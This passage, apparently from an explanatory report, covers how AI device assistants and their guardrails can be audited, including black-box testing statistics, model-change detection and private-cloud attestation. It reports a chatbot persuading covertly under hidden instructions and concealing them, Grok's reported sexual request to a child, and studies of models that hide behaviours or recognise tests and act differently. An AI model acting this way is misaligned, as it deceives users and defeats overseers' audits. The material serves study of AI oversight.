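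On five-point scales, people in the first group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people who used the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but their trust in it did not measurably differ, and they used it about as much during the experiment. These small differences between averages do not show how many people recognized what the chatbot was doing. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary customers might notice less.

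In the experiment, the instructions to argue for and against basic income were identical except for the words that set the side, yet the chatbot raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it, compared with 1.8 when arguing against it. Someone who compared the two texts would have had little reason to expect this difference. The researchers also checked one of the two models, DeepSeek V3.2, and found that it did not reveal its instructions when asked. An owner therefore learns very little from asking an assistant whether it has hidden goals and hearing nothing alarming.

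Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to persuade more openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. That conclusion is reasonable for political opinions, but it has limits. The experiment covered only one issue, which few people feel strongly about, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. But they also used a restrained instruction and did not train the model to be more persuasive, so a determined company might achieve more. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close election.

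The result applies much less to commercial influence through an AI device. The chatbot could bring up basic income only when the conversation gave it an opening, whereas people who ask their glasses where to eat or their speaker which batteries to order are already asking for a recommendation. An instruction to favor a partner would not need to change anyone's beliefs, because the owner may accept the first recommendation.

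## How far can guardrails be tested from outside?

Anyone who owns an AI device can ask it for something it should refuse and see what happens. This is a black-box test, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. A refusal shows that some guardrail worked once, but showing that it will keep working for millions of owners is much harder.

### Where the guardrail is

Companies can put guardrails in the model, in separate filters, in the firmware or in the hardware. Outsiders can use black-box tests to probe all of these to some extent, but they often can't tell which one they are seeing.

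| Location | Example | What a black-box test can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The assistant has learned not to identify strangers | Whether it refused this time | Whether training, the system prompt or a filter caused the refusal |
| Filter | A program blocks replies about elections | Whether a reply reached the owner | How often the model writes replies that the filter has to block |
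| Firmware | The camera stops when something covers the recording light | Whether the rule worked under the conditions tested | Whether other conditions switch the rule off |
| Hardware | A button disconnects the microphones | Whether the assistant stops responding | Whether the microphones have really lost power |

A tester can open a device to check its hardware but cannot inspect a filter on a company's server in the same way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying filters separately from the rest of the system.

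A made-up example shows why this matters. If a model writes a harmful reply to a fraction *m* of questions, and a filter catches a fraction *f* of those replies, owners receive a harmful reply to

*m* × (1 − *f*)

of their questions. A model that goes wrong 1% of the time behind a filter that catches 90% gives a visible rate of 0.1%. So does a model that goes wrong 10% of the time behind a filter that catches 99%. The two products look identical from outside until the filter breaks down, when one becomes ten times as harmful as the other.

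### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a guardrail fails with probability *p* on each question. The probability that it passes *n* independent questions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, the tester sets this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a device answers 300 test questions without a failure, its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be as high as 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Meta reportedly sold seven million pairs of its glasses in 2025. If each owner asked one question a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 70,000 failures daily.

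To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure. Asking one pair of glasses a question every ten seconds, day and night, would take almost a year. Even then, if users asked seven million questions a day, there could still be up to seven failures a day on average.

Public tests of AI models are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would pass all 313 questions in StrongREJECT, a public test set, 73% of the time. The largest test set in the review had 2,100 questions. A model that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of 0.14%, or about 10,000 failures a day under the same assumption about glasses.

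These daily totals only make sense if the test questions resemble what owners ask. Most owners probably ask about plants and menus, so a failure rate measured on dangerous requests would greatly overstate the number of failures in ordinary use. If testers instead used the same mix of questions as owners, nearly all their trials would involve questions that no guardrail needs to stop.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer trials. The method estimates how likely each test question is to produce the unwanted behavior, then uses the riskiest questions to predict behavior at a much larger scale. The prediction still depends on the test questions resembling future ones.

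### Why the trials are rarely independent

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that the system stays the same throughout. If an assistant always gave the same answer to the same question, a tester who asked 30 questions ten times each would have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1%.

Real assistants fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers collected 20 responses to each prompt from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. A single response gave a different verdict from the majority for about 7.5% of the prompts. Testers therefore need to repeat their questions. They also need to vary them, because *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures were concentrated on particular inputs. A guardrail that failed only in Portuguese, for example, could pass any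 number of tests in English.

Developers' own figures can have the same weakness. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some counts reported by AI companies could not be treated as independent trials. OpenAI's figure, for instance, came from repeated attempts at a single task. If a company reports a failure rate of 0% without the number of trials, readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the true rate.

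AI devices are even harder to test because the system changes over time. If a company installs an update after 200 of 300 trials, only the last 100 apply to the current version, and the bound rises to 3%. A year-long test would probably span many updates.

Because assistants personalize their answers, a clean result from a new account may not apply to an owner whose assistant has months of stored memories. However many questions the tester asks, the result also does not cover accounts for which the company has remotely turned the guardrail off.

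### Detecting a silent change

Testers could at least discard old results if they knew when a model had changed. Researchers have made good progress on detecting such changes in models that companies offer to programmers through an endpoint, an internet address to which software sends questions.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens (the short pieces of text that make up a reply) rather than examining the replies themselves. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for shifts much larger than an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply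 and two said they could not share details.

The method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and just 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace did so. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the model gives the tokens scores of *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

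e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses. When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If a change to the model raises one score by just 0.01 and *T* is 0.001, that token becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A tester would see a model that used to alternate between two words suddenly settle on one.

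The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly monitoring would cost only about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Neither method identifies what changed, because a new system prompt, a compressed model or different hardware can each shift the output. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues instead compared the model behind an endpoint with a trusted copy on the tester's own computer. Testers cannot do this when the company has never released the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that honest providers also alter a model's output through settings they do not document, so a difference does not prove that anyone has swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay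 For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and answer them with the advertised model.

These methods would be difficult to use on glasses or a speaker. The owner cannot set the temperature or see token probabilities, and the assistant may add web results or memories to the question before the model receives it. A tester could still ask the same questions every week and compare the answers, but would have trouble explaining any difference. Researchers at MIT had this problem when they tracked language models' answers during the 2024 American election. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that after Kamala Harris's nomination, the models associated words such as "charismatic" less with Joe Biden and more with Harris. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers cautioned that the news had not necessarily caused the shifts.

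### Alexa's answers about Trump and Harris

In September 2024, a video on X showed a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it gave her a list of reasons. Other owners who asked both questions appeared to get the same result.

Amazon called this "an error that was quickly fixed." The Washington Post's *Amazon’s Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) used internal documents to connect the answer to Info LLM, software Amazon added to Alexa the previous year to make it more accurate. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* explains that nothing blocked the answer because Amazon had written manual overrides for questions about Trump and Biden but not about Harris, since few people asked about her. In the 43 days after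 she entered the race, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times.

This explanation came from one unnamed source who knew what Amazon had told congressional staff. It is plausible and fits the internal documents, which show that Info LLM produced the answer and no override stopped it. But it does not establish whether the software itself favored Harris. Without the override, the software might have praised Trump as much, but outsiders could not check because the override hid its answers about him.

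It is also unclear why the answers depended on the device. On other devices, including the Echo Show, Alexa answered the Trump question by saying that the 2020 election would take place on November 3, 2020, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote*. A laboratory that tested only an Echo Show would have found an outdated answer about the election and missed the uneven guardrail.

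The case also shows why testers should choose their questions deliberately. Harris accounted for 1.6% of the questions in Amazon's figures, so a test of 100 questions drawn at random from that mix would have had about a one in five chance of including none about her. The woman in the video needed only two questions because she asked the same thing about both candidates.

Amazon added an override for Harris within two hours of the video appearing, and later extended its overrides to all candidates and some other election questions, Fox Business reported. Such fixes can make the results of a retest look better than they should. The following month, Alexa no longer made some factual errors that the British fact-checking organization Full Fact had reported to Amazon. But when Full Fact asked different questions, it found new errors of the same type, according to *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving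 more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024).

### Grok's reported request to a child

In October 2025, the Canadian journalist Farah Nasser said that her 12-year-old son was talking to Grok about soccer in the family's Tesla when it asked him to send nude pictures. Grok had reached Canadian Teslas that month. Nasser said the setting for adult content was off, but so was the children's mode, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025). Her son had chosen a voice called "Gork", which the car described only as a "lazy male".

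Nobody recorded the conversation, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC could not verify it. Nasser was driving at the time. After she parked, she sent the children inside and filmed herself questioning Grok. When she asked what it had wanted her to send, it answered "A nude, probably", according to Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request*. It later denied saying this to a child and suggested it had meant a newt.

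Grok's reply is weak evidence about the earlier conversation, since a language model may go along with a leading question even when it has no record of the event. But the video is useful evidence about the guardrail, because it shows Grok making sexual remarks to an adult. If the adult setting was off, as Nasser said, turning it off did not prevent those remarks.

Tesla did not respond to CBC, and xAI replied only with an apparently automated message, "Legacy media lies". The cause could have been the instructions for the Gork voice, the model's training or a filter that did not apply to that voice. Grok may also have misheard the boy. An outsider would need xAI's records of the conversation and the instructions in use that day to decide between these explanations.

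It is also unclear whether the children's mode would have prevented the request. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Grok with accounts representing teenagers and found that it produced sexually violent language and other harmful material even in Kids Mode. It tested Grok on the phone app, the website and X, so the results may not apply to the version in Tesla's cars.

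### The debate over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for a rigorous audit. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They may miss unusual failures, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem. Testers also learn little about causes, partly because a model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match how it reached that answer.

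Casper and colleagues say a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The rule of three is consistent with this, since it assumes independent trials and an unchanging system. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, so they can examine and modify the model itself, and to see documents such as the company's internal test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the company's premises or run their tests on its servers without copying the model.

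Device makers have an interest in this debate. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues cite this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Training data and source code describe how a company built a system, but the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. A black-box test examines the finished product, and auditors can apply the same test to several companies' systems. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't reveal what developers intended or whether they worked responsibly, so the two papers disagree less than their titles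 suggest.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a statistical test in which someone bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a device complies with a rule until the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains nothing by providing more evidence. If the auditor presumes that the device doesn't comply, the company has a reason to open its records. A device that went through 300 trials without a violation would still be presumed compliant under the first approach, but those trials might be far from enough to show compliance under the second.

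Black-box tests have caught serious failures. In the Dutch authority's simulated emergencies, an assistant falsely promised an ambulance. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok had generated in about a week and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, including 30 images of young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Such a large sample was possible because Grok's images were publicly visible on X. A smart speaker's responses at home are not public, so a similar study of AI devices would need many willing owners.

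One experiment also found that white-box tools do not always do better. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. They then gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behavior. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best black-box tool, in which another model wrote varied passages for the target to continue. None of the white-box tools matched that rate.

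This result supports black-box auditing less than it seems to, at least for AI devices. The investigator could write its own system prompts and bypass the normal chat format, which the owner of a speaker can't do. The best tools also lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit. The experiment mainly shows that auditors need better tools to make full use of white-box access, which is a poor reason to deny them that access.

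### Models that recognize a test

Later research has made it hard to accept Cen and Alur's claim that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Engineers deliberately wrote the test-detection software in Volkswagen's cars, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in the study distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and at the best layer it scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the models acted on the difference, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed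 how often it took covert actions.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. The same paper cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 brought it up unprompted 11% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

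None of these experiments used glasses or speakers, so it is unknown how often an assistant on such a device detects a test. Tests would probably be harder to detect if volunteers mixed them into ordinary use of their own devices, but a thousand volunteers asking ten test questions a day each would need 300 days to ask three million.

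## Do verifiable private clouds close the gap?

Black-box tests show how an assistant answers, but not what the company's servers do with the question. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing are server systems meant to provide evidence about this. All three are verifiable private clouds, meaning the company tries to prevent even its own staff from reading people's requests and gives outsiders some way to check.

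A model has to read a request to answer it, so the data center needs the unencrypted words. This rules out the simpler option of end-to-end encryption, which stops Meta from reading WhatsApp messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in 2024, acknowledges that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to keep certain data. A provider may even break the promise by accident, for example when a new version of its service records more than the old one did.

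### How a phone chooses a server

Private Cloud Compute starts with a measurement of the server's software. A measurement is a hash, a short value that a computer calculates from a file of any size. If *s* is the software and *H* is the hash function, the measurement is

*m* = *H*(*s*).

Changing a single character in *s* gives a completely different *m*. With a 256-bit hash, the probability that another program happens to produce the same value is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so two files with the same measurement are almost certainly identical.

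Apple adds each measurement to a transparency log, a public record that it can extend but not secretly alter. Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the entries in pairs repeatedly until one value, the root, remains. If the operator removed an old entry, the log would no longer be consistent with roots that other people had saved. To confirm that a log of *n* entries contains a particular one, a checker needs about log₂ *n* other hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

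The server then has to prove what it is running, a process called remote attestation. Its processor contains a Secure Enclave, an isolated section that protects the server's secret keys from copying. The server presents a signed statement containing *m* and a public key. A phone can use that key to encrypt a message that only this server can open.

The phone checks that Apple has certified the server and that *m* matches a version in the log. If either check fails, the phone doesn't send the server anything. Otherwise it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can decrypt it. The equipment that routes requests through the data center doesn't have the keys.

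This prevents Apple from showing researchers one program while answering requests with another, but it doesn't prevent Apple from adding a harmful version to the log. Apple promises to publish the program files within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are out, so in theory a harmful version could answer requests for up to three months before researchers could examine it. Apple could not remove the entry later without someone noticing, whereas a company with ordinary servers could delete such code and leave no public trace.

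### Keeping staff and attackers out

These checks would achieve little if an administrator could log in to a server and copy the requests. Apple therefore left out the remote login and debugging tools that engineers normally use to repair servers, and only a fixed set of logs and statistics can leave the machine. The server deletes each request after answering it and replaces its storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes any data left in storage unreadable.

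Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Another company relays each request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple, and the phone encrypts the request for only some of the servers. If *k* out of *N* servers can open each request, and the choice doesn't depend on the user, a compromised server could read on average

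*k*/*N*

of all requests. With made-up values of 20 and 10,000, that would be 0.2%, and the attacker could not choose whose they were.

To make tampering harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's parts before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers reach the data center. Researchers can't repeat these checks by downloading software.

### What Apple publishes

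Apple publishes the program files for every version of the server software that answers requests. It also offers a research environment that runs a slightly modified version on a Mac. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, outside auditors and some researchers had access before Apple opened these resources to everyone on October 24, 2024.

The files include unencrypted copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware, which Apple had not offered for any earlier product. Researchers can therefore examine low-level software from Apple's servers more easily than the Hamburg team could examine the firmware in Meta's glasses.

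Apple has published part of the source code on GitHub, as 9to5Mac reported, but promises only "a subset" of the code that matters most for security. Researchers have to examine the rest as compiled programs. Apple encourages this work with rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, according to Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers*.

### Siri, Gemini and Google's data centers

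In January 2026, Apple and Google (2026) announced Apple's move to Gemini-based models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June, explains that the move meant extending the system to Google Cloud, the first time it had run outside Apple's own data centers. Apple still uses its own servers too.

Apple's server models include one for most tasks, one for images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles complex reasoning and uses other software on a person's behalf. Only AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers, according to iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini*. The Next Web reports that the model on Google's servers has 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Simple requests stay on the device, and moderately difficult ones go to Apple's servers.

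Google's role in the model and the hardware doesn't mean that Siri requests go to Google's Gemini service. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said no Gemini client code runs on iPhones, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. He and other Apple executives said Siri AI does not use Google Assistant, Google Search or the infrastructure that runs models for Google's customers. Apple still approves all the Private Cloud Compute software on Google's servers, and its devices reject software it has not approved.

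Apple says all its original privacy requirements still apply, including that nobody but the user can access a request, that the server keeps nothing afterward, and that researchers can verify the software. Google's staff should therefore be no more able than Apple's to read a Siri request.

However, the hardware behind these promises has changed. Apple designed the chips in its own servers, but on Google Cloud it relies on Intel's processors, NVIDIA's graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. To compensate, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

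These are strong commitments, but the detailed accounts so far come mainly from the companies involved. In June, Apple said the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It promised to update its security guide later in the year, but does not appear to have announced that the set is complete. Someone who bought a HomeView in November therefore had to assume that all the protections were in place.

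### Google's Private AI Compute

In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google similarly promises that user data in its own system is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the system was first used on Pixel phones, for summaries in the Recorder app and for Magic Cue, which helps people find information stored in Google services. Google has not said that its home speakers or planned glasses will use it.

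Apple's phones compare a server's measurement with a public log. Google's phones depend more on Google, according to the security firm NCC Group, which reviewed the system at Google's request. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), each phone has a built-in public key, and an internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service uses the private key for a server only if another internal service, Borg Prime, has checked the server's attestation. The phone relies on Borg Prime to do this check correctly.

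The NCC team concluded that the design gives users a high level of protection against a rogue employee, but that "Google, as a whole organization," could expose their data if it decided to. The team considered this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model, and whoever designs a chip could build in a way to copy the data. Computing on encrypted data would avoid the problem in principle, but today's methods can handle only simple tasks, and a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks do.

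The review took 100 person-days, including 15 for writing the public summary, and found 11 problems. The team rated three as medium risk and none higher. Two of these could let an attacker overload the software. The third might let Google work out who had sent a request if only one person was contacting the system at the time. Google replied that the traffic from its many users makes such matching difficult.

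The reviewers didn't assess the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers. They also had to rely on Google for some of the evidence. To check that a crash would not save a copy of users' data, for instance, they watched over a shared screen while Google staff crashed three programs. No copy appeared, but the reviewers could not confirm that other programs never handle user data.

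Google publishes hashes of its server programs in a public ledger, which lets outsiders see when a program changes but not what it does. At the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised the servers. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to pay researchers for finding flaws.

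### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that people could ask an AI model to summarize their WhatsApp messages without letting the company read them. Meta later used the system for private chats with its assistant, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. The servers use AMD processors and NVIDIA chips. Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, relays requests to hide users' IP addresses, and its competitor Cloudflare publishes signed hashes of the software.

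NCC Group and another security firm, Trail of Bits, reviewed the system in 2025. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Meta fixed 16 and partly addressed four before the launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The remaining eight were minor, and Meta explained why it had left them unfixed.

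One of the serious flaws was that an insider at Meta could have used settings loaded after the measurement to make the server run malicious code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. Another let an attacker who had once compromised a server keep reusing its old attestation. Meta fixed both, but until then users could not have relied on a valid attestation.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report 21 findings, 16 of which Meta had fixed by the end of the review. Like Trail of Bits, they found that the app did not properly verify the version of AMD's security firmware. They did not review the internal procedures of AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare or Fastly, and they warned that Meta might launch a different version of the code than the one they read.

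Bakos Lang and colleagues also point out that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Meta might be able to target individuals if it persuaded either company to cooperate. The main deterrent is the damage to the cooperating company's reputation if the public found out.

During the review, Cloudflare's record was a collection of signed hashes. It did not appear to be a true append-only log, because it lacked the structure that makes a missing entry detectable. According to PPC Land, Meta's later technical paper describes an append-only log, so Meta may have corrected this.

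| | Apple: Private Cloud Compute | Google: Private AI Compute | Meta: Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known uses | Apple Intelligence, including Siri AI | Features on Pixel phones | WhatsApp summaries and private AI chats |
| Available to outside researchers | Program files, some source code, test environment | Hashes; further access only for auditors Google admits | Server program files; hashes of models and system prompts |
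| Outside review | Early access for auditors, then open to everyone | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |
| Not covered | Most source code is unpublished | AMD's technology, phone apps | For NCC Group: suppliers' procedures, later versions of the code |
| Chip makers users must trust | Apple; on Google Cloud, also Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google and AMD | AMD and NVIDIA |

### Attested software can still misbehave

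Remote attestation identifies the program a server is running. If that program contains an instruction to save every photo, the attestation will still be valid. Somebody has to read the program to find the instruction, which is why access to the files matters so much. Accidental flaws can also remain, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding one in Private Cloud Compute.

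The measurement also has to include everything that can change the program's behavior. Anderson and colleagues could not immediately tell whether some of Google's programs relied on settings outside the log. If the position of a remote switch is not part of the measurement, two servers with identical attestations could treat two owners differently.

These systems are most useful for checking what happens to data after the server has answered. If Amazon handled Echo recordings on a system like Apple's, researchers could examine the server's program to check Amazon's promise to delete them, and the speaker could be built to send recordings only to servers running that program.

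### Models, system prompts and filters

An assistant on an attested server could still give bad advice or follow an undisclosed instruction to recommend a partner's products. To check for this, outsiders need to know whether the attestation covers the model, the system prompt and the filters, and whether anyone can examine them.

Meta's system is the best documented in this respect. Meta publishes hashes of the models and system prompts, but shows the contents only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A separate model, whose contents are also private, runs in its own protected environment and checks whether each summary complies with Meta's standards. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the system prompts and found them suitable for their tasks, but that judgment applies only to the versions they saw.

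Even a hash of a secret prompt shows outsiders when the prompt changes, so Meta could not quietly alter it as somebody altered Grok's in 2025. A hash could also help authenticate a leak. If Meta hashes only the text, anyone could hash an alleged copy and compare the two values, although a single misplaced space would prevent a match. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing the private files with a third party, which could prove what the servers had been running if someone later raised concerns.

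Apple says the software protections on its servers cover "all code and model assets", so nobody should be able to swap a model unnoticed. But its list of the files it publishes mentions the operating system, applications and other executable programs, not the models. The phone assembles each request and sends it to the server with the prompt included. Some of Apple's instructions may therefore be in the phone's software, where researchers could look for them, as they did in the macOS test release in 2024. Apple does not explain whether its servers add more instructions.

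In Google's system, separate safety modules check the model's answers for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted material. These modules run in protected environments, and NCC Group included them in its architecture review. Google's ledger contains hashes of application programs, but Google does not say whether the ledger also covers the models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) or the system prompts.

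Strong privacy can also make guardrails harder to investigate. In the case of the Canadian boy who was talking to Grok, xAI's record of the conversation might have shown what went wrong. A company whose servers keep nothing has no such record, and it can't search past requests to find out how often a guardrail failed. It needs other methods, such as reports from owners or anonymous statistics, which Google says it uses.

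### What reproducible builds would add

A reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program file, lets outsiders connect published source code to the measurement in the log. Anyone can compile the code, hash the result and compare the two values. If *C* is the published compiler and its settings, and *c* is the source code, the check is whether

*H*(*C*(*c*)) = *m*.

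If the values match, researchers can study the source code knowing that the server runs software built from it. They would still have to trust the compiler, as Thompson's backdoor shows. They could reduce that risk by examining the compiler or building it with an unrelated one.

Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend open-source code and reproducible builds for every part of Meta's system. Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult. On its *WhatsApp Private Processing* page for security researchers, Meta describes some components as "expected to be open-sourced", which is a weaker commitment than publishing them all.

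The same method would not make a model understandable, because its weights come from training on enormous amounts of data and no short, readable source code explains its answers. Publishing the weights would solve several of the problems with black-box tests, but nobody could find out what the model would refuse just by reading the file.

### Trust in the chip makers

When Apple introduced its system, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Apple designs the chip in its own servers, certifies the machine and approves the software. The system can protect users well against criminals and individual employees, but someone who distrusts Apple as a whole has little reason to trust a certificate it issued.

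The move to Google Cloud may help close the gap. Where Apple requires two vendors to attest, neither vendor alone could get an iPhone to accept a false attestation. But Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and involving more companies creates more places where a flaw could occur.

Meta's system depends heavily on AMD and NVIDIA. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe the two companies' protections as relatively new, with an "imperfect track record". They note that NVIDIA runs the service that verifies its attestation and doesn't publicly document how the attestation works. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list a vulnerability in the firmware for Intel's isolation technology in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's in April. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks on such hardware.

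An attestation can include the chip's firmware version, which lets a phone refuse servers that lack a known fix, but this check doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported.

### Glasses and speakers outside the guarantee

A verifiable private cloud protects only the requests a company sends through it. The Kenyan contractors could look at pictures from Meta's glasses, which they couldn't have done if the pictures had gone only through a system that worked as Private Processing should. Meta has evidently built a more private kind of server than the one that handled those pictures.

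Even if Meta sent every photo through Private Processing, the firmware in the glasses would still control when to take one and whether to turn on the light. The light would still stay dark when a wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings, as the Hamburg team found. Attestation also would not show whether a smart speaker had woken by mistake, because the server would treat the recording as a request either way.

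The phone or other device also has to check the server's attestation, using software from the same company. In Meta's case, WhatsApp does this, and its source code is not public. If an update made the app skip the check or send a second copy of the messages to an ordinary server, the attestation from Private Processing would look the same. Researchers could look for such a change by unpacking the app, as Buchodi did with the companion app for Meta's glasses. With glasses or a speaker, they would first have to get a readable copy of the firmware.

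## What must companies disclose by law, and what may researchers examine?

A company that keeps its firmware unreadable must still disclose some information about it to regulators and buyers, and occasionally to the public. The European Union has the most demanding rules, several of which took effect in the second half of 2026. The United States has fewer rules, and many are voluntary or limited to one state. Researchers can try to find out what the law doesn't require companies to disclose, within the limits of copyright law and the companies' terms.

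### Security reports and lists of components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product with software that can connect to a network, including smart glasses, speakers, displays and phones. It also covers the manufacturer's servers if the product could not perform one of its functions without them. Much of a cloud assistant may therefore fall under the act, but only for security purposes.

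Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Severe security incidents have a similar schedule. These duties apply even to devices sold years ago. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but they don't have to publish their reports.

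*Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in October owners of Meta's glasses complained that the glasses had recorded conversations without their consent after a firmware update. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not explain the cause. It is unclear whether a fault like this, with no known attacker, counts as a severe incident under the act. If it does, the authorities should have received an explanation, even though owners still have not.

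Most of the act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up a software bill of materials, a list of the components their software contains. The list must cover at least the top-level components, so it may omit the software those components include. Regulators can demand the list, but manufacturers decide whether to show it to buyers. If Meta had published a list naming a face-recognition library, researchers would have had a useful clue to NameTag, but the list wouldn't have shown whether Meta had turned it on for anyone.

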